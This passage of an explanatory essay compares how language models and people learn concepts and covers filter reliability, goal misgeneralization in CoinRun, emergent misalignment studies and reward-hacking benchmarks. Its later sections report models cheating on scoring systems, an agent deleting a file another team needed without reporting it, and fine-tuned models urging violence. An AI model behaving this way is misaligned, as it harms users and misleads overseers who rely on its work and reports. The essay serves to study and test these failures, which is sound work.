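where P(h) is how plausible the concept was beforehand and |h| is how many numbers fit it. There are 50 even numbers up to 100, but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. One example therefore favours powers of two by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Four examples favour them by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. To judge a new number, the player averages over all the concepts that are still possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

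Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave 255 sets of examples to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. People's answers were close to this calculation even after one example. But when given a single number, such as 15, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. With four examples, it came about as close to the calculation as people did.

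o1-mini's answers looked more like those of a player who picks the one concept that best explains the examples, ignoring how plausible it was beforehand. When the only example is 15, that concept is "the number 15". People used nearness as well as rules, so after seeing 10 and 3 they were fairly willing to accept other small numbers. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because each human figure averages at least nine people, who can disagree with one another, while the o1-mini figure averages ten runs of the same model.

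Newer models also seem to settle on one rule. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments. In one number game, the examples were 15, 39 and 35. Only 18% of people accepted 41, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 accepted it every time, presumably because it is odd. People may have noticed that all three examples are below 40. Their caution is sensible by the same calculation, since there are only 25 numbers from 15 to 39 but 50 odd numbers up to 100.

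The researchers chose this case because it is extreme. Across all the text experiments, the best model's answers accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, compared with 93% when the researchers used the answers of one half of the people to predict those of the other half. The fit has improved with newer and larger models, but much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding. Many of the questions, such as who is to blame when several people contributed to an accident, have no right answer, so a model that differs from people is not necessarily wrong.

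Models come much closer to people when a concept has an exact rule and they get regular feedback. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), researchers at Brown University repeated an earlier human experiment with ten language models. The learner has to work out what an invented word such as "wudsy" means. The objects vary in size, colour and shape, and after each set of up to five, the learner is told which ones were wudsy. Some rules depend only on the object itself, such as "blue or small". Others require more complex logic because they depend on the rest of the set, such as "the same shape as a yellow object".

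Greater logical complexity made learning harder for both people and models. By the last quarter of the task, people were labelling 93% of objects correctly under the simpler rules and 79% under the more complex ones. GPT-4, the 2023 model, got 99% and 74%, and Gemma 7B, a much smaller Google model, got 97% and 78%. Across their four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models fitted people's behaviour at least as well as the best existing models, which start with a built-in set of logical operations.

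However, when the researchers asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling, its final rule was equivalent to the right one for only 44% of the simpler rules and none of the complex ones. It tended to list features of earlier examples. For "circle and blue", it gave "large and blue", which fit 85% of the objects. Unlike the models that defined a haiku and then misjudged one, GPT-4 mostly applied the rules it stated. Under the simpler rules, 96% of its labels agreed with its own rule. The researchers had no usable descriptions from people, who may well have used similar approximations.

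These experiments suggest that models are most like people when the evidence settles the answer. Any good learner will give similar answers after seeing 75 labelled objects. Models and people differ more after seeing only one or three numbers, when much depends on which concepts the learner already finds plausible. Nobody seems to have tested the strongest models of late 2026 on either task.

### When the brain-like parts do little of the work

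Xu and colleagues also used their model's activations to predict brain activity in three people looking at pictures, with good results in areas that respond to objects and faces. Such results alone don't justify inferring that the model and the brain compute something in the same way. Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, tested this kind of inference by removing the most brain-like parts of 17 models.

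The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B. The researchers had recordings of electrical brain activity from people doing the same task with icons. They compared these with the models' attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. A head counted as brain-like if its outputs differed between the eight kinds of pattern much as the brain signals did. To find the heads that mattered most for the answer, they swapped activations between prompts, as Nikankin and colleagues did with sums.

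The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.02. Removing the heads that mattered most for the answer lowered accuracy by up to 43 percentage points more than removing the same number at random, and this largest drop came with about an eighth of all heads removed. Removing the brain-like heads lowered accuracy by at most 13 points more than random removal, with about a quarter of all heads removed. The brain-like heads contributed something, but they were a poor guide to where the models solved the task.

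One kind of attention head attended most to the symbol that occurs only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. People's eyes also tend to rest there, and these heads matched people's gaze in all 17 models. But removing them lowered accuracy less than removing heads at random. In Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 63.5% after the researchers removed 800 of them.

Pinier and colleagues used one kind of brain signal and only eight patterns, so other recordings might identify more useful heads. Other heads may also have compensated for the ones they removed. Still, their results are a good reason not to treat Xu and colleagues' brain predictions as evidence of a shared mechanism. A model's activations can resemble brain activity because both reflect the same features of the picture or pattern, even if the model and the brain then use those features differently.

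### Teaching concepts instead of waiting for them

If ordinary training leaves gaps between human and model concepts, developers could try to train models on concepts directly. They have done this in several ways, using "concept" to mean quite different things.

In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum published Bayesian program learning, a method for learning handwritten characters. It treats each character as a small program for drawing it, made of strokes and the relations between them. After one example of an unfamiliar character, the system picked out another example from among 20 characters with an error rate of about 3%, slightly better than people. It could also draw new examples that judges had trouble telling from those drawn by people. But the researchers had to build in the idea that characters consist of pen strokes and train the system on recordings of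 people drawing, and that knowledge is of little use for recognizing other things, such as birds.

Concept bottleneck models, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, rely on labels instead. To identify a bird, the network first predicts features that people have named, such as wing colour and beak shape, and then predicts the species from those features alone. If an expert notices that the network has the wing colour wrong, they can correct it, and the network predicts the species again. These models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on knee X-rays and somewhat less accurate on birds. The main drawback is that someone has to label the features in the training pictures, and the network can't use a feature that nobody listed. Later work found that the score for a named feature, such as wing colour, can also carry information about other things.

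Meta's Large Concept Model, from December 2024, uses "concept" to mean roughly a whole sentence. A separate system turns each sentence into a list of numbers that is similar whichever language the sentence is written in, and the model learns to predict the list for the next sentence instead of the next token. This helped it summarize text in languages it had not been trained on. But the model depends on the separate system to turn its predictions back into words, and small errors in the numbers can produce a wrong or clumsy sentence. A sentence is also a strange unit for a concept, because even "The penguin swims" contains at least two, and predicting it as a whole doesn't teach a model to recombine them.

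Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Concept Training for Human-Aligned Language Models*, make a smaller change to ordinary training. After "this website is safe to", the next word in the text might be "browse", but "visit" or "access" would do as well. Ordinary training treats these alternatives as mistakes. The new method also rewards the model for giving a high probability to any word in a set T\* of suitable synonyms:

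loss = (1 − λ)(−ln p(browse)) + λ(−ln p(T\*))

where p(T\*) is the total probability of the words in the set, and λ sets how much this part counts. Suppose the model gives 0.10 to "browse", 0.25 to "visit" and 0.15 to "access". The ordinary loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30. The set as a whole has a probability of 0.50, so its loss is only 0.69. With λ at 0.5, the combined loss is 1.50.

The researchers used one Llama model to suggest the synonyms and another to choose among them, so the data needed no human labeling. They then briefly trained three Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, further. This brought the models' activations closer to people's judgments of how similar pairs of words and sentences are. With λ at 0.5, the models also predicted the exact noun, verb or adjective about 3 percentage points more often. Replacing the synonyms with random words made the results worse, so the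 meaning of the words in the set mattered. The models became slightly worse at predicting text as a whole, because most tokens are words like "the" or fragments of words, which the new part of the loss doesn't cover.

Some of the improvement may have come about because these models spent more of their training on nouns, verbs and adjectives than the comparison models did, since the new part of the loss applies only to those words. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the exact nouns, verbs and adjectives without their synonyms, which would have shown how much the synonyms added. Knowing that "browse" can replace "visit" is also only a small part of having a concept. A model could know this without knowing that a penguin is a bird or that a mechanical robin is not. The researchers did not test whether their models had become better at reasoning or answering questions.

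## What concept learning means for reliability

A company may want to know whether its chatbot will still refuse dangerous requests when people phrase them in new ways. That depends partly on how the chatbot learned to refuse, because stored answers, shortcuts and concepts fail in different circumstances.

### Three ways to miss a dangerous request

Suppose a company trains a filter on several thousand requests that its staff have marked as dangerous or harmless. A filter that has only memorized these requests can block the dangerous ones and close copies of them. It misses a dangerous request that has been reworded, or one about a poison that was not in its training data. Any test with new requests will reveal this failure.

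A filter that relies on a shortcut might block every request containing a word such as "poison" or "bomb". It does well on new requests from the same source as its training data, because most of the dangerous ones contain such words. It fails when a harmless request contains one of these words or a dangerous request doesn't. For example, it blocks a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous to toddlers, and lets through someone who asks how to make a poison but uses its chemical name.

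The filter may also have learned the wrong concept. Suppose everyone who made a dangerous request in the training data also sounded hostile. The filter could then learn to recognize people who want to hurt someone, when the company wanted it to recognize requests whose answers would help someone do serious harm. It might detect hostility in any wording and in several languages, and so pass tests that the word filter fails. But it would let through a dangerous request from a polite stranger who claims to be a chemistry teacher, and block an angry teenager who wants revenge in a video game. Rewording the test requests would not reveal the problem as long as the dangerous ones still sounded hostile.

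The line between a shortcut and a wrong concept isn't sharp, so one could also call a hostile tone a shortcut. But the hostility filter keeps working through many more changes than the word filter, so its owner has more reason to trust it by the time it fails.

Large models probably use all three methods at once, which makes them hard to vouch for. Imagine a test of 1,000 dangerous requests. A mixed filter blocks 500 because they resemble stored examples and another 400 because they contain a telltale word. The remaining 100 depend on its concept of danger, which catches only half of them. Its score is

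(500 + 400 + 50)/1,000 = 95%

A filter that has a sound concept and catches 95% of every kind of request gets the same score. But people trying to get around a filter avoid well-known requests and telltale words, so all their requests are like the last 100. The mixed filter blocks 50% of these, and the sound one blocks 95%. Similarly, detours showed which of the taxi networks were fragile.

The company could score the three groups separately, but only if it already suspected which cues the filter uses. Even if it found a sound concept inside the filter, the filter could still be unreliable, because another mechanism could override that concept, as happened with the syllogisms.

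### CoinRun

Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how a system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it became good at getting there. When they moved the coin, the network generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as skilfully as before.

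Getting the coin and going right had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the network could not learn the difference from the reward. To see more precisely what it had learned, the researchers let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had usually been. The part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different things, both wrong, and nobody could have known this from the training scores.

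The number of coins collected can also overstate an agent's success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helped a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level was enough. Adding a few polite but dangerous requests to the training data might help the company's filter in the same way, but someone would first have to notice that all the dangerous requests already there sounded hostile.

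### Emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can generalize too. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Rote learning would have been safer here, because merely memorizing 6,000 insecure programs would not have led GPT-4o to recommend violence.

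In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect with bad advice. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that had become more active, and steered the model with 1,000 of them. The most effective one, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it reduced such answers in the misaligned models.

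They suggest that GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Further training on bad answers strengthens whatever makes those answers more likely, including the model's representation of a villain. Villains also do many other bad things, so the model starts to behave badly in other ways too. On this account, the model already had a reasonable concept of a villain, and the training made it behave like one. Deleting the concept might not be a good remedy, because a model probably needs it to recognize a villain's request.

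Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the steering experiment on four open models. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after further training on bad advice. Strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. However, only a fifth of the researchers' candidate features worked, and those that had risen most in training were not the most effective. Steering also doesn't prove that training on bad advice caused misalignment through these features. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) partly addresses this by extracting a persona representation before any misaligned training.

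Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They measured how close various prompts were to the bad training data in the original model's activations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were. The researchers averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts and picked the layer with the strongest correlation, which makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it is. Still, models simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this.

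Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice, which cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average. In one model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own "misalignment direction" reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. If both models had acquired the same evil persona, one would expect removing either direction to reduce misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a seemingly rapid recovery from misalignment was largely due to differences in the length of the training answers.

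There is strong evidence that persona features can cause malicious behaviour, but weaker evidence that further training installs one general evil character. Both sides could be partly right if training strengthens a villain feature mainly for prompts that resemble the training data.

### Recognizing cheating and cheating anyway

A model can have the right concept and still not act on it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 got high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks instead of doing them, which researchers call reward hacking. When o3 had to write a fast program, it wrote one that found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. METR then asked o3 ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference,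 and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

Judging a plan afterwards is easier than resisting it at the time, so these answers alone don't show that o3 recognized the cheating while it was working. But METR also found reasoning about such tricks in the steps o3 wrote out before answering. On some other tasks, o3 consistently said its cheating was what users wanted, which suggests a wrong concept of the task. Cheating can therefore come from having the wrong concept or from failing to act on the right one, and the remedies differ. Explaining what counts as cheating might help a model that has the wrong concept, but o3 often seemed to know already.

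In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for current models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

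These figures are useful to someone choosing an agent for similar work, because a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. They are much weaker evidence of what a model understands. The agent that deleted the file might not have understood that the other team needed it, or might have understood and deleted it anyway. GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate might reflect a sound concept of what users want, or training that covered most of the tricks the scenarios allow. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found no clear relation between capability and attempts to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, so the rates shouldn't be read as a ranking of understanding.

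The average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 has an average of 0.8%. The rates also don't carry over well from one test to another. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs in Gray Swan's test but had a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a test from the Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. o3's rate was more than 43 times higher on one of METR's sets of tasks than on another, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the set with the higher rate.

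According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that even a low rate of cheating matters because agents get many chances to cheat every day. At 0.8%, an agent would cheat eight times in every thousand chances. That could be tolerable if someone checks the work, but not if the agent has access to a company's payroll.

### How to test for the right concept

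The company with the filter should start by rewording test requests while keeping the danger the same, and by changing the danger while keeping most of the words. When only one request in a pair is dangerous, the filter should get credit only if it handles both correctly. Otherwise, a filter that blocks everything would earn half marks. People should check that the new versions are no harder than the originals, because a drop in score caused by harder questions can be mistaken for a sign of memorisation, as may have happened with the reworded exam questions. Testers should also vary the instructions around a task, since *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that behaviour resembling cheating was highly sensitive to the prompt.

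If the filter is a language model, the company should test whether it can classify requests, write borderline examples and respond to real requests, as well as define a dangerous request. Potemkins show that a model can define a concept correctly and still misapply it. Some tests should give the model a job in which danger comes up without anyone mentioning safety, because a model that labels a request as dangerous when asked might still help with it halfway through a long task.

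Comparing these answers is an easy way to check whether the model is consistent with itself. If it calls a request dangerous in one conversation and helps with it in another, at least one response is wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the correct answer. Agreement is less informative because a wrong rule can also produce consistent answers, as Benny's did and the hostility filter's would.

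Domingues and colleagues measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content, in models before and after further training on bad answers. They also train control models on good answers to the same prompts, to separate the effect of the bad answers from that of the subject. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment behaved badly in quite different ways. The overall rate would therefore be little help to a bank that cared most about deception, or to a school that cared most about abusive language.

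Evidence from inside a model can sometimes reveal a problem before its behaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active with only 5% bad data, while the score on their misalignment test was still 0%. The score rose only once the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored 0% on the main test.

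This is promising, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, and they could compare each model before and after a short period of further training. Finding no suspicious feature does not show that a model is safe. For now, internal evidence is more useful for deciding where to do more testing than for declaring a model fit for use.

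Most importantly, tests should include cases that matter in use, even if they are rare. For the filter, these are requests from people trying to get past it. Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against help with chemical weapons include attacks that continue over several messages, and GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts. An attacker can try again, so the company also needs to know how often someone succeeds after many attempts.

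The hard part of testing for cheating is including tricks that nobody has warned the model about. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds detectable opportunities to cheat into ordinary programming tasks, so no person or other model has to spot the cheating. It also measures whether a warning in the prompt prevents tricks that the warning doesn't mention. A model that has a good concept of cheating and acts on it should avoid these tricks too, while a model that has only learned a list of forbidden tricks may not.

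### Whether performance is enough

Someone could object that a buyer should test a model on a large random sample of the work it will do and ignore whether it has learned concepts. People took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. Talk of concepts may even do harm if it persuades buyers to trust a model without testing it.

The work of Li and colleagues gives this view some support. Distance from the training data predicted bad answers without any claim about the model's character, which is a reason to distrust human labels such as "evil persona". But they measured that distance in the model's activations, so their results are also a reason to look inside models.

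The objection is right for a good deal of work. If a firm sorts a million similar invoices a month and someone corrects the mistakes, the firm can learn nearly everything it needs to know from the error rate on a random sample. The objection is much less convincing when failures are rare and serious, because a model that makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases will probably make none in a test of 1,000. It also fails when people change their behaviour in response to the model, as they do with a filter, because a sample of last month's requests cannot represent the requests people will invent to get past it.

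A larger test sample does not always reveal what a model has learned. In CoinRun, the network's score on a million more levels with the coin at the end would not have shown that it was ignoring the coin. Any claim about what a model has learned is a prediction about untested cases, and only performance on those cases can confirm it. A defender of measured performance can fairly say that the test should have included levels with the coin moved. But someone had to ask whether the network had learned to get the coin or just to go right before they would think of moving it.
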